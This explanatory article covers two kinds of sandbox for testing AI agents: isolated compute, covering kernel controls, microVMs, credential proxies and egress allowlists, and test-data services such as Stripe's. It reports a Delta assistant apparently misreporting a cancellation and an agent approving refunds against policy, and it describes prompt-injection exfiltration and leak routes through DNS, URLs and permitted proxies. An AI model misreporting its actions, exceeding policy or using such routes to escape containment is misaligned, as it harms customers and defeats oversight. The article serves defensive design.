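# Compute sandboxes and test-data sandboxes for evaluating AI agents that take actions

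## Agents that take actions, and the two meanings of "sandbox"

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs change files, records or other systems. Companies use agents to write software, cancel airline tickets and refund customers. Before a company trusts an agent with that kind of work, it will want to test it somewhere safe, which engineers call a sandbox. They use the word both for an isolated place to run code and for a test version of a business service, with fake customers and fake money. A developer who sets up only one of these can truthfully report that the agent "ran in a sandbox" even though it could still have caused a real loss.

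### How an agent acts

A language model produces text, which has an effect only when a program reads it and acts on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes this process. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. When a task calls for a tool, the model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and inputs. The program finds the request, carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and either requests another tool, in which case the process repeats, or finishes.

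"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic. The developer's program carries out some requests, and the model's supplier carries out others, as Anthropic does for web search. In both cases, ordinary software stands between the request and its effect, so there is always a place to put a safeguard. With a developer's tool, the model has access only to the tool's description and result, not its code, so an agent can misreport its own action if the result lacks detail or the model misreads it.

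Some tools run code on a machine, such as a shell command, a file edit, or a script the model just wrote. Others ask an outside service to change a record, for instance to refund a payment or cancel a ticket. The two look alike in the agent's loop, since each call is a name and a few inputs, but they affect different systems. A script changes the machine that runs it and anything else that machine can reach. A refund changes the payment company's books and then somebody's bank balance, even if the request came from a locked-down server.

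Such requests require an endpoint and a credential. An endpoint is an address at which a service accepts requests from programs, and a credential is a key, token or password that proves to the service what the caller may do. To request a refund, for example, a program sends the details and a credential to the payment service's endpoint, and the service either issues the refund or refuses it.

### A refund agent

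An online shop might use an agent to handle complaints. A customer writes that she paid for two lamps and received one. The agent reads her message and writes a short script to find her purchase in the shop's order file and work out the price of the missing lamp. It then sends the payment service a request to refund that amount.

The script might accidentally overwrite the order file it was supposed to read, or run forever and use up the machine's memory. An attacker could also cause harm deliberately, because the complaint is text from a stranger. According to *What is an AI sandbox?* (2026), a guide from LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, models cannot reliably distinguish trusted instructions from hostile text when both are in their input. A complaint containing a hidden command (an attack called prompt injection) could lead the agent to write a script that copies the whole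 order file to an outside address. If the shop keeps its payment key on the same machine, the script could send that too. Even if the agent writes nothing harmful itself, the script may install a software library that contains harmful code.

The refund can go wrong even when all the code runs correctly. The agent might refund both lamps. It might get no reply to its request, try again and pay twice. It might refund a payment that the customer has already disputed through her bank, and the shop could then lose the money a second time. Or it might give a refund that the shop's own rules forbid. *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale* (Amla, 2026) mentions a customer-service agent that began approving refunds against company policy, though this is a second-hand account from a consultancy executive and is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

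View from the Wing's *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026), a travel blog post, describes a more detailed case. A passenger with a round trip between New York and Los Angeles, booked with airline miles, asked Delta's AI assistant to cancel the outbound flight and keep the flight home. The assistant replied that it had done so. Delta's refund record, however, listed both flights, with all 32,400 miles and $11.20 in taxes returned. The airline reportedly then wanted nearly twice as much for a new one-way ticket. The blog suggests that because a round trip can be a single ticket with two coupons, a request to cancel "a flight" may have cancelled both. The assistant would then have described what the passenger wanted without checking what Delta's system had done. This is one passenger's story, and the cause is a guess. If the guess is right, the error happened even though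 no code ran or reached anywhere it should not have, and an approved tool sent an acceptable request to the correct system.

### Two questions and two definitions

A compute sandbox controls what the script can reach. It is an isolated place to run code, with enforced limits on files, processes, credentials and network access. LangChain points out that a separate place to run code, a temporary folder or a time limit is not enough to make a sandbox, because the boundary has to stop the code from reaching the machine that hosts it. In a decent compute sandbox, the refund agent's script has a copy of the relevant orders, no payment key, and access to few or no outside addresses, so if it malfunctions, the shop loses only the copy.

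For the refund, the shop needs to know what happens when a permitted request arrives. It can find out before any customer is involved by using a test-data sandbox, a set of harmless records and endpoints that respond as the live service does but have no real effects. In PayPal's sandbox, a developer sends requests using the credentials of fictitious accounts, PayPal creates a mock transaction for each, and the developer looks it up on a separate test site. Stripe's *Test your integration* describes the same idea, with test card numbers and test keys that let a developer simulate a payment without moving money. The shop can invent a customer with two lamps on her order, have the agent handle her complaint, and then check the test records to see how much it refunded and how many times. It can also see what the agent does when the service refuses a request.

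The word "permitted" matters here because an agent that issues refunds must be able to reach the payment service. However strongly the shop isolates its code, it must still allow that access. LangChain, which sells compute sandboxes, acknowledges that sandboxing doesn't change the permissions an application gives an agent through its tools.

Compute sandboxes are used for both security and testing. LangChain describes developers giving each test run a fresh compute sandbox, so that one run's files do not affect the next, and also running agents' code in compute sandboxes in production, the live system with real customers, money and records. The refund agent would need its compute sandbox most in production, because it writes a new script for every complaint and nobody reads the script before it runs. The test-data sandbox cannot be used in production, because its refunds are simulated and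 real customers are owed real money.

Both kinds of sandbox are often confused with a staging environment, which is a copy of an application that developers use for testing before release. It is hard to tell from the name which systems the copy can affect, since some staging environments have their own database and others connect to the production one. If an agent in staging makes payments with a live payment key, it will pay out real money.

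### Where the two senses came from

The security sense is the older of the two, at least in print. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) dealt with programs that load modules written by other people, such as add-ons for a database or for the desktop publishing program QuarkXPress. A fault in an add-on could corrupt the main program's data. Giving each module its own hardware-enforced region of memory would prevent this, but a call from one region to another often took a hundred to a thousand times as long as an ordinary call. Wahbe and colleagues instead rewrote the module's code. Before each instruction that might write or jump to an unsafe address, they inserted two more that forced the address back into the module's own segment of memory. They called this sandboxing, and it slowed the modules by about 4% on average. The technique keeps a bad address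 from affecting anything outside the module but does not detect it, so a faulty module can keep running and producing wrong results.

Three years later, *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, 1996) applied the idea to the operating system instead of memory. It focused on the viewers that web browsers opened to display downloaded documents. Anyone could have made the document, and older versions of one popular viewer let a malicious file read or write the user's other files. The paper's program, Janus, monitored the viewer's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or making a network connection, and blocked any that its policy did not explicitly allow. The paper used "sandboxing" to mean confining a program to a restricted environment where it can otherwise act freely, and credited the term to earlier work in a slightly different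 setting.

Goldberg and colleagues stated the assumption behind their design: a program can do little harm if its access to the operating system is suitably restricted. That is about right for a document viewer, which can do little harm once confined because it has authority over only its window and some temporary files. The assumption does not hold for the refund agent, because it makes its most expensive mistakes through a connection that the shop opened on purpose, to a company whose computers the shop's operating system does not control.

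The other sense developed among people who sold services to businesses and was in use by the mid-2000s. In June 2006, PayPal issued a user guide to its Sandbox, replacing one from December 2005 (PayPal, 2006). The Sandbox generated fake bank accounts and card numbers for developers and simulated the checks on them. It had its own email system, which sent receipts for test purchases to an inbox that only the developer saw. Developers could also practise refunding a test buyer. PayPal did not switch on fraud detection in the Sandbox, so a purchase that succeeded there might have failed in the live system.

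Salesforce, which sells customer-record software, used "sandbox" for a copy of a customer's real records, whereas PayPal's sandbox held invented ones. destinationCRM's *Getting Testy in the Sandbox* reports that Salesforce announced Salesforce Sandbox at its 2005 conference and planned to release it by the end of January 2006. According to IT World Canada, one click would give a customer a complete copy of its production database for trying out changes, at $25 per user per month, or $18 for the configuration without the data. Changes to the copy did not affect the original, but the copy contained real people's details, so it met only part of the definition of "harmless" used here. Salesforce now offers an add-on that masks sensitive data in its sandboxes, and it suggests using the sandboxes to test AI agents.

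Wahbe's and Goldberg's groups wanted to limit the damage that untrusted code could do, while PayPal's developers mostly wanted to know whether code they had written themselves worked. An agent's owner has both concerns, which is probably why the double meaning of "sandbox" causes more trouble now than it did in 2006. Lawyers have since added a third, unrelated sense, the "regulatory sandbox", which CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes as a supervised environment for companies developing AI.

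### The same word on today's product pages

Stripe's *Sandboxes* defines a sandbox as an "isolated test environment", and OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* offers an "isolated, Unix-like execution environment", but the two products isolate different things. Stripe isolates records, so payments made in the sandbox never go to the card networks and the customer's live account doesn't change. OpenAI isolates a workspace with files, a command line and installed software, where the agent's code runs. It recommends keeping approvals, billing and audit logs outside that workspace, in what it calls the harness, which also runs the agent loop. Stripe now gives coding agents a command that creates a Stripe sandbox with working keys and no registration. An agent could run that command from inside an OpenAI sandbox, and so use both kinds at once, if the network rules allowed the connection.

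Some vendors use different words for the two ideas. Metorial's *Test changes safely with sandboxes* reserves "sandbox" for the environments where customers try out changes, and uses "enclave" for the isolated compute where every tool call runs. The distinction is sensible, but the vocabulary is one company's, and a reader used to OpenAI's documentation will take "sandbox" to mean the isolated compute.

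The label "sandbox" sometimes fits neither definition. HiveMQ, whose software connects industrial equipment, lets customers switch an agent into "Sandbox Mode". HiveMQ's *Train Your Agent (Sandbox)* explains that the agent then receives made-up readings, such as a temperature between 18 and 30 °C, but its actions are real. It sends emails and opens support tickets, with a note that the data was simulated. A refund agent set up this way would pay out real money in response to made-up complaints. HiveMQ intends the mode for demonstrations and training, warns prominently about the real actions, and tells customers to use a staging environment with real data to test whether an agent is ready for production.

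## Compute sandboxes: limiting what code can reach

The refund agent's script must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or contact another computer. It does this by making a system call. A compute sandbox either restricts which system calls the kernel will carry out, as Janus did for document viewers in 1996, or sends the calls to a different kernel.

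Limits in the operating system cover every process, however it started. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, explains why checks in the harness aren't enough. The harness can inspect each tool call before it runs, including the command that starts a script, but it can't monitor what the script does next, and attackers often use a permitted program to start a forbidden one.

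Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, found a related weakness in four open-source personal assistants. In each, the code that controlled which files the agent could open ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. An attacker who took over the text-processing code could therefore get around the file restrictions.

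### Files

A typical sandbox lets the script read and write files in a folder called the workspace, and gives it read-only access to the system files it needs, such as the Python interpreter. The refund agent's workspace is the folder with its copy of the orders.

One way to build this is with mounts, which attach a disk or folder at some point in the file tree. The operating system can make a mount read-only. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox whose system disk is read-only, with a temporary layer in memory on top. If the script edits a system file, the edit goes into the temporary layer and disappears when the job ends. The workspace also has a read-only base, with a writable disk over it, so the sandbox can work out exactly what the job changed. The sandbox returns those changes as a patch, and a separate program that the agent cannot reach accepts or rejects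 each file before anything in the original folder changes.

Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a program restrict its own file access without extra disks. The program gives the kernel a list of paths and the operations to allow on each, such as reading under the system folders and reading and writing in the workspace. The kernel then refuses every other file operation that the rules cover, for that program and any program it starts. Landlock doesn't require administrator rights, so it suits a developer's own laptop.

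### Processes

A script can also interfere with other programs or use up the machine's resources. Containers, a common way to package server software, use namespaces to keep programs apart. A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of some system resource, such as the list of running processes. The refund script, in its own process namespace, cannot see or stop the shop's other programs. If it runs in a new network namespace, it has no outside connections until somebody adds one.

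System-call filters work at a lower level. With seccomp, Linux's filtering mechanism, a developer lists the calls that a process may or may not make, and the kernel enforces the list. A script that adds up lamp prices doesn't need to load a driver or inspect another process's memory. Blocking the calls for these actions also reduces the amount of kernel code that a hostile script can attack.

Control groups, or cgroups, cap the memory and processor time that a set of processes can use. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives a sample configuration for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. The sample allows one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary storage. If the refund script went into an endless loop and filled its memory, it would hit the cap and the rest of the server would keep working.

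### Credentials

Some code needs a key to do its job, so file rules cannot hide the key from it. *CapSeal* (2026) argues that a key is unsafe in any component that outsiders can steer and that has outside connections, which describes most agents. A model that has read a key can copy it into a tool's input, a log or a summary.

The usual remedy is to keep the key outside the sandbox and add it to the request after it leaves. In Ghosh's system, the code inside the sandbox has only a placeholder. It sends its request to a proxy, a program on the host machine that forwards traffic. The proxy checks that the destination is one of the exact hosts the key is for, then replaces the placeholder with the real key in one header, a labelled line at the top of a web request. In traffic it can read, the proxy blocks the placeholder anywhere else and removes the key from the reply if the service repeats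 it.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of this arrangement. The sandboxed code held no key and sent no authorisation header, yet GitHub's response to its request identified the account. A search of the sandbox's 20 environment variables and 12 likely locations for credential files found no secrets. All 16 checks in the test gave the intended result, which is good evidence that the method works in ordinary use but little evidence of whether it would withstand a determined attacker.

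METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses the same method in Hawk, its platform for running evaluations. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* warns that some web addresses send a request's headers back to the sender. If the proxy adds a key to such a request, the agent gets the key in the reply, so METR tells users to specify the paths on which the key may be sent. A more basic limit is that a script that cannot read the payment key can still send requests through the proxy that use it.

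### Egress

Egress is network traffic that leaves the sandbox. The safe starting point is to deny all egress, then add an allowlist of destinations. By default, a sandbox in Hawk can reach only the cluster's name server and the other containers in the same test. At Hawk's stricter setting, users must list each allowed host by its exact name.

Network rules based on domain names work better than rules based on numeric addresses because, as Podala Narasimha points out, the addresses of outside services change. But an attacker who controls a name can give a harmless address for the check and a different one for the connection. To prevent this, Ghosh's proxy looks up the name once, refuses private and internal addresses, and connects to the address it checked.

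A DNS lookup can also leak data, because the program chooses which name to look up and can encode a secret in it. Ghosh's sandbox has no network card, so the host does the lookups instead. NVIDIA recommends a milder measure, which is to limit lookups to trusted name servers.

An allowlist of hosts may permit more than its owner expects. By default, the proxy in NVIDIA's OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, checks the host, the port and the program making the connection, but allows any kind of request to any path on that host. Hawk's stricter proxy accepts only the methods meant for fetching information when the request is to an ordinary allowed host, and for GitHub it lets an agent copy a repository but not upload changes. METR notes that an agent can still send data out by including it in the address of a fetch request.

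### A guarantee in four conditions

A few developers state exactly what their sandbox guarantees. Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, trained agents to use a command line and ran each command under four conditions. Here P is the command and every process descended from it, W is its working directory, R is a fixed set of system paths, and T is a time limit.

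- writes(P) ⊆ W. Every file that the command changes is in W. The refund script can alter or delete its copy of the orders, but not the shop's order file.
- reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R. Every file that the command reads is in W or R. The script can read the copied orders and load Python, but it cannot open a payment key stored elsewhere on the machine.
- net(P) = ∅. The set of network connections is empty. The script cannot send customers' details away, and it cannot contact the payment service either, so the refund request has to come from the harness.
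- wall(P) ≤ T. The command runs for at most T, measured by the clock on the wall rather than by processor time. In Su and Wen's experiments the limit was 10 seconds, so a script stuck in a loop would stop then.

Landlock enforces the first two conditions. A launcher enforces the third by starting the command in a new network namespace with no outside connections. A watchdog process outside the sandbox enforces the fourth by killing the command and all its descendants when time runs out.

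The guarantee applies only to commands that pass a filter, which rejects text that looks like a recursive deletion or a fork bomb (a program that copies itself until the machine is exhausted). The filter is needed because none of the four conditions caps memory or the number of processes, and a fork bomb can do a lot of damage in 10 seconds. Matching text patterns is a weak defence, since the same program can be written in many ways. A cgroup limit on memory and processes would be better. Su and Wen also don't prove that their mechanisms provide the guarantee, which is normal for a sandbox built to train models.

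Even a perfect implementation would let out one thing, the script's printed output, which the agent needs to do its job. If the script calculates the wrong price for the missing lamp, the agent will request the wrong refund even though all four conditions hold.

### Sandlock

Many agents need network access, and a developer can't always write the sandbox's rules in advance. For example, installing a software library requires the internet, but running the tests afterwards usually doesn't. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a process sandbox for this situation. It runs on an ordinary Linux machine without administrator rights or a container.

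Sandlock gives Landlock or a seccomp filter the rules that are fixed before the program starts, such as which folders it may read, and the kernel enforces them directly. When a decision depends on what the program does, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox.

When the refund script tries to connect to a host, the supervisor reads the destination once and checks its own copy against the allowlist. If the destination is permitted, the supervisor makes the connection itself using that copy, so the script cannot switch to another address after the check. The supervisor can also withdraw network access partway through a run, and it can hold file changes in a separate layer until the developer keeps or discards them.

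Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock's overhead on a workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor and 8 GB of memory, running Linux 6.18. They timed `/bin/echo`, a program that does almost nothing, and took the median of 20 runs after a warm-up. Sandlock added about 5 ms, for a total of about 6 ms. Docker, the best-known container software, took about 44 times as long, or roughly a quarter of a second. The difference matters when a coding agent runs dozens of short commands a minute while somebody waits.

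After start-up, Sandlock's effect on speed depended on the task. The Redis database handled about as many requests with Sandlock as without it. But when the supervisor had to handle each network message, a small round trip took 55 microseconds instead of 20, still far less than the time a language model takes to reply.

There is less evidence on security. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file or exceed a memory cap, and all ten gave the right result. They call the evaluation preliminary. Sandlock caps memory by counting the address space a program requests, and they concede that cgroups are stronger against a program trying to exhaust the machine's resources. Their threat model excludes kernel flaws. They recommend a small virtual machine for running hostile code from many customers on one machine.

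### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

The argument for a virtual machine is that it has its own kernel. Code in a container makes its system calls to the host's kernel, so a single kernel vulnerability can be enough to let it escape, as Podala Narasimha says. A process sandbox like Sandlock has the same weakness, although its rules may block the calls that a particular attack needs.

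gVisor puts another layer in between. It is a program that does the work of a kernel, and it intercepts the container's system calls and handles them itself. METR's *Isolation Levels* explains that an attack written for the host's kernel then meets gVisor's reimplementation instead. A microVM, or small virtual machine, has a complete kernel of its own running on virtual hardware. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud service Lambda, keeps start-up quick by imitating only a few devices, according to *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026). To reach the host, an attacker would have to break out of the software that runs the virtual machine. Docker's *Isolation layers* shows that even Docker, whose name is almost a synonym for containers, now runs coding agents in microVMs.

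| Kind of sandbox | Kernel that handles the code's system calls | Also shared with the host | Typical start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Sandlock) | The host's | Files and network, subject to rules; hardware | About 6 ms |
| Container (Docker) | The host's | Memory allocation, network, hardware | About a quarter of a second |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | gVisor's, which runs on top of the host's | Some memory allocation and file handling; hardware | 161 ms |
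| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Its own | Network, hardware | 1,055 ms from scratch, 69 ms from a snapshot |

The information on sharing comes largely from *Locked In, Leaked Out* (Anjali and Swift, 2025), a study of how programs on one machine interfere with each other. The study lists gVisor as sharing the host's kernel, while METR counts gVisor as a boundary in front of that kernel. Both descriptions are reasonable because gVisor handles system calls but relies on the host for memory and storage. All four kinds share the physical hardware, so none rules out attacks through the processor.

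The first two times in the table are from Wang and Zheng's workstation. The other two are medians from *Nanvix* (2026), which timed 1,000 cold starts on an Intel Xeon server, from sending a request to a small web program until the reply arrived. A plain process took 3.3 ms on that test. Starting from a snapshot is so much faster because a snapshot is a saved copy of a machine that has already booted. Wang and Zheng list Firecracker at about 100 ms and gVisor at about 200 ms, so the results evidently depend a lot on which steps are timed. I would trust only their order of magnitude.

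Sandboxes can also add delay after start-up. In the Nanvix test, a round trip then took 121 microseconds for a plain process, 240 for Firecracker and 387 for gVisor. gVisor started faster than a freshly booted microVM but was slower per request. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in a healthcare company, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to each new connection and made sequential file reads 20 to 40% slower. The model took 500 to 3,000 ms to respond, so the difference hardly mattered. The refund agent writes one short script per complaint, so a microVM's delay would be acceptable too.

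Hardening a sandbox can also cause less obvious compatibility problems. According to METR, none of Hawk's hardened options can give a sandbox a graphics processor, and some of its microVMs cannot run a browser with the browser's own sandbox switched on.

The best choice among the four depends on the threat, so a single ranking from weakest to strongest would be too simple. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for Macs, accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but says the comparison with a rule-based process sandbox depends on the threat. For example, a microVM with the shop's real order folder attached and an open network connection would protect the host's kernel very well but do little to protect the shop's customers.

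### Inspect: a sandbox for evaluations

In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes how it runs agents that may be good at breaking into computers. Inspect, the institute's open-source evaluation software, runs outside the sandbox. When the model issues a command, Inspect sends it into the sandbox and collects the result. The model also runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't need to contain the model or the API key for calling it.

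The toolkit treats isolation as three separate choices, so an evaluator can match the sandbox to the risk. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation stops the model from taking over the machine that hosts the sandbox, and network isolation controls which other systems it can contact. The toolkit began with Docker containers for simple tests, Kubernetes for larger environments, and Proxmox virtual machines for high-risk work. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* now lists several more options from other organisations. UK AISI has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt the toolkit.

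An evaluator still has to check where each tool does its work. According to UK AISI's documentation, Inspect's standard tools for shell commands, Python and text editing require a sandbox, but the tool call itself runs in Inspect's main process. Hawk refuses to use Inspect's "local" option, which counts as a sandbox in the settings but would run commands with access to the evaluation software's own files and credentials.

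At its "strict" level, Hawk does not start a test unless it can apply all of that level's controls. But it does not check the sandbox for escape routes first, and METR tells users to review the permitted destinations themselves before a sensitive run.

### NVIDIA's priorities

NVIDIA had a different setting in mind, a coding agent on a developer's computer that might read hostile instructions in a downloaded project. Its red team requires three controls:

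- Block network access except to known destinations, so that an attacker cannot extract data or control the machine remotely.
- Block writes outside the workspace. Some files run automatically, such as the `.zshrc` file that a terminal loads when it opens, and a script that can edit one can have its code run later, outside the sandbox.
- Block writes to the agent's configuration files, even inside the workspace. These can contain commands that the agent's software runs outside the sandbox, so NVIDIA would not let a user approve such a change through the agent.

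The red team recommends, but doesn't require, blocking reads outside the workspace, giving the sandbox a separate kernel, and keeping secrets out of the sandbox by adding them to requests outside it. It also recommends sandboxing the whole code editor and everything it starts, and clearing out old sandboxes before code and secrets build up in them. An action that would break the rules should need a person's approval each time, even if it was approved before. NVIDIA worries that people who see too many approval requests will approve them without reading, so the allowlist should be useful as well as short.

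The order of priorities suits a coding agent better than the refund agent. A shop that gives an agent access to its payment service should require that the key stay outside the sandbox.

### What a compute sandbox leaves open

A sandbox can contain only the effects that pass through the boundary it enforces, and only while that boundary works. Ghosh notes that agents have got past such boundaries in practice.

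Some of an agent's work may happen outside the sandbox. METR points out that the sandbox's network rules do not apply to tools run by the model's supplier, such as web search. A developer could block all internet access inside the sandbox and still leave the agent with a search tool that reaches the internet. METR advises treating the decision to turn on such a tool as granting network access.

A permitted service can also reach places that the sandbox itself can't. Ghosh gives the example of a server that supplies modules for the Go programming language. The server fetches material from other places on request, so an agent that may contact only this server could still use it to send data elsewhere. Removing the server from the allowlist would prevent this, but the agent could then no longer install the modules it needs.

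Of the services the refund agent is permitted to use, the payment company has the widest reach. Hawk's proxy can restrict requests by host, method and path, and a similar proxy at the shop could allow refund requests and block everything else. Such a rule would treat refunds for one lamp and for two lamps the same way, because both requests have the same host, method and path.

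## Test-data sandboxes: harmless records that behave like real ones

With a test service, the shop can see whether the agent refunds one lamp or two. It should also test the agent on payments that the service won't refund, such as one the customer has already disputed through her bank or one a member of staff refunded an hour ago. Her complaint could read the same in every case, so the difference has to be in the record.

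### Control states

A control state is a condition of a record that determines whether the system permits, holds, refuses or reverses an action. A condition can affect one action and not another. For example, the service refuses to refund a disputed payment but still accepts evidence from the shop. The customer's name is not a control state for refunds, because changing it would not affect how the service handles them.

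All four responses occur with Stripe refunds:

- According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a shop can refund a completed payment in one part or several, as long as the total does not exceed the original charge.
- Stripe holds a card refund as pending if the shop's Stripe balance is too low to cover it. It can also hold a request until a person approves it. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* lists default rules for keys tagged as belonging to agents, and creating a refund is one of the actions they cover. If nobody approves the request within 14 days, it expires.
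- Stripe refuses to refund a payment that the customer has disputed or that the shop has already refunded in full. The refusals have their own codes in Stripe's *Error codes*, such as `charge_disputed` and `charge_already_refunded`.
- An accepted refund can still fail if the customer's bank cannot process it. The money then goes back to the shop's Stripe balance, which can take up to 30 days, and the shop has to pay the customer some other way.

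A fake endpoint that always returns "success" has no control states. Stripe publishes a program close to this, stripe-mock, which it uses for basic checks on its own software libraries. The program rejects incorrectly formatted requests, but its responses are hardcoded and it stores nothing. A developer who requests a particular error gets a success response.

Suppose each lamp costs $40, so the customer paid $80. The agent requests a $40 refund, gets no reply, and sends two new requests for the same amount. The real service would permit the first two requests, because they add up to $80, and refuse the third. With stripe-mock, all three would succeed, and so would a refund of a disputed payment, so the shop would never learn what the agent does after a refusal. The agent might tell the customer the truth or pass the complaint to a person, but it might also look for another of her payments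 to refund. For the `charge_already_refunded` error, Stripe advises inspecting the existing refunds and trying a different charge only if the first was the wrong one.

The example also shows that refusals don't catch every mistake. The second refund was already a mistake, but Stripe would have allowed it. The shop therefore has to check the amounts in the test records as well as the agent's response to errors.

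Stripe's *Test your Billing integration* recommends stripe-mock for automated tests and describes it as closely reflecting the real service's behaviour. The program's own documentation contradicts this and is the better guide because it lists the limits.

### The path of a payment

Stripe records each attempt to collect money in an object called a PaymentIntent, whose status changes as the payment proceeds. The main branches are these:

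```
new payment ──► authorised ──► captured ──► refunded
     │               │             │
     ├──► declined   └► cancelled  └──► disputed ──► won
     │                                      │
     └──► blocked                           └──────► lost
```

When a payment is authorised, the customer's bank sets the money aside, and the shop takes it by capturing the payment. The shop can capture immediately or wait until it ships the goods, but by default it has seven days to do so. An agent can't refund a payment that has only been authorised, because the shop hasn't taken any money yet. It has to cancel the PaymentIntent instead. Stripe's *How Payment Intents and Setup Intents work* explains that cancelling releases the held money and cannot be undone.

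A payment is declined when the bank refuses it, and blocked when Radar, Stripe's fraud-prevention system, refuses it. The shop's program gets the same kind of error in both cases, according to Stripe's *Testing use cases*. After a decline, the PaymentIntent goes back to waiting for a payment method, so the customer can try another card.

A dispute begins when the customer asks her bank to take the money back. Stripe removes the disputed amount and a fee from the shop's balance, and the shop can submit evidence. If the shop wins, it gets the amount back, but Stripe's pages are inconsistent about whether it also gets the fee back. A shop that uses the sandbox to test its bookkeeping should therefore check this against a real dispute.

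Some banks send an inquiry before they open a dispute. During an inquiry, no money leaves the shop's balance, and the shop can still refund the customer. An inquiry and a dispute make a good pair of test cases because the same complaint needs a different response in each. They are also easy to confuse, because Stripe sends a `charge.dispute.created` event for both, and the program has to read the status inside it to tell them apart.

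The PaymentIntent can also mislead an agent, because its status stays "succeeded" after a refund or a dispute, as Stripe's *Payment status updates* notes. Stripe records those changes on a separate object, the charge. An agent that checks only the PaymentIntent could conclude that a disputed payment is fine to refund.

### Choosing a branch with a test card

In a Stripe sandbox, the developer chooses the branch by paying with a particular made-up card number. Stripe's *Testing* lists dozens of them. These are the ones that matter most for refunds and for the branches in the diagram:

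| Branch | Card number or input | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 4000 0000 0000 0002 | The payment fails at once |
| Blocked as fraud | 4100 0000 0000 0019 | The payment fails at once |
| Disputed | 4061 2199 4639 3810 | The payment succeeds, and a dispute follows shortly afterwards |
| Inquiry | 4000 0000 0000 1976 | The payment succeeds, and an inquiry follows |
| Dispute won or lost | `winning_evidence` or `losing_evidence`, sent as the shop's evidence | The dispute closes with that result |
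| Slow refund | 4000 0000 0000 7726 | The refund is pending at first and succeeds later |
| Failed refund | 4000 0000 0000 5126 | The refund appears to succeed, then fails after a few minutes |
| Dispute after a partial refund | 4000 0084 0000 0795 | A partial refund leads to a dispute over the rest |

The authorised branch doesn't need a special card. The developer's program asks to capture the money later, and the payment stops at that point.

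Seeding means filling a test-data sandbox with chosen records before a run. For the refund agent, the shop would create a customer, charge her $80 with one of these cards, and add an order for two lamps to the agent's copy of the order file. It could then repeat the test with the same complaint and a different card. If the agent behaves differently, the payment record is the most likely reason, although agents also vary from run to run.

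With the last card in the table, Stripe creates a dispute over the remaining $40 if the agent correctly refunds $40 for the missing lamp. If the agent wrongly refunds both lamps, there is no dispute. A test that counted disputes as failures would therefore penalise the correct refund and pass the wrong one.

The results for some of the fraud cards depend on the shop's settings. Radar always blocks the card in the table, but it may allow another card marked "highest risk", or send a card marked "elevated risk" to a person for review. The test is informative only if the sandbox uses the shop's production fraud rules. Stripe also skips the security-code check if a developer leaves out the code, so that check cannot fail.

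### Results that arrive later

Stripe reports a declined payment in its reply to the request. It reports disputes, their outcomes and failed refunds later, in a separate message to the shop's server. Stripe calls the change an event, and the address that receives the message is a webhook endpoint.

An agent's loop may have ended by the time the event arrives. With the failed-refund card, the agent requests a refund, reads "succeeded", tells the customer her money is on its way, and finishes. A few minutes later the refund fails. Some other part of the shop's software has to receive that event and restart the agent or alert a person. A test that ends with the agent's last message would miss the failure.

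In production, any refund can change status after the first reply. In the sandbox, only refunds on the two refund cards do so, and refunds on every other test card succeed immediately. A shop that tests only with the usual card, 4242 4242 4242 4242, therefore won't see the status changes that can occur in production.

An agent may also check for a new record too soon. Stripe warns that its search results lag behind its records, so a record the agent has just created may not appear. If the agent creates it again, the result could be a duplicate. It is safer to look up the record by the identifier in Stripe's first reply. Events may also arrive out of order.

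### Moving a subscription through time

Some control states take months to reach. If the shop also sold light bulbs by subscription, its agent might have to handle a free trial about to end or a failed renewal. Stripe's test clocks let a developer move simulated time forward for a chosen customer instead of waiting.

Stripe's *API and advanced usage* uses a $50-a-month subscription as an example. The developer sets the clock to January 1, adds a customer with a test card, and starts the subscription. Stripe collects the first $50 and marks the subscription active. The developer then moves the clock to February 1, and Stripe creates a draft invoice for the second month. When the developer moves the clock forward another hour, Stripe finalises the invoice and collects the payment.

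A seven-day trial works similarly. The subscription starts on January 1 with the status "trialing" and a $0 invoice. By January 5, Stripe has sent an event signaling that the trial will end soon, and on January 8 it charges the customer. To make that charge fail, the developer uses the card 4000 0000 0000 0341, which Stripe saves to the customer's account but cannot charge.

Test clocks only move forward, by at most two billing periods at a time, and Stripe deletes each simulation after 30 days. Developers can also use Stripe's command-line tool to trigger a single event on its own and check that the shop's server receives the message. Stripe notes, however, that these events don't correspond to real subscription records in the sandbox. An agent that received one and tried to look up the subscription would not find a matching record.

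### Harmlessness and fidelity

A test-data sandbox has to meet two conditions. The wording here is not an industry standard, but it makes the trade-offs easier to see. Suppose the sandbox and production start with matching records, and a program sends both the same calls c₁, …, cₙ in the same order. Let N_sandbox and N_production be the sets of states that each service allows the record to enter next.

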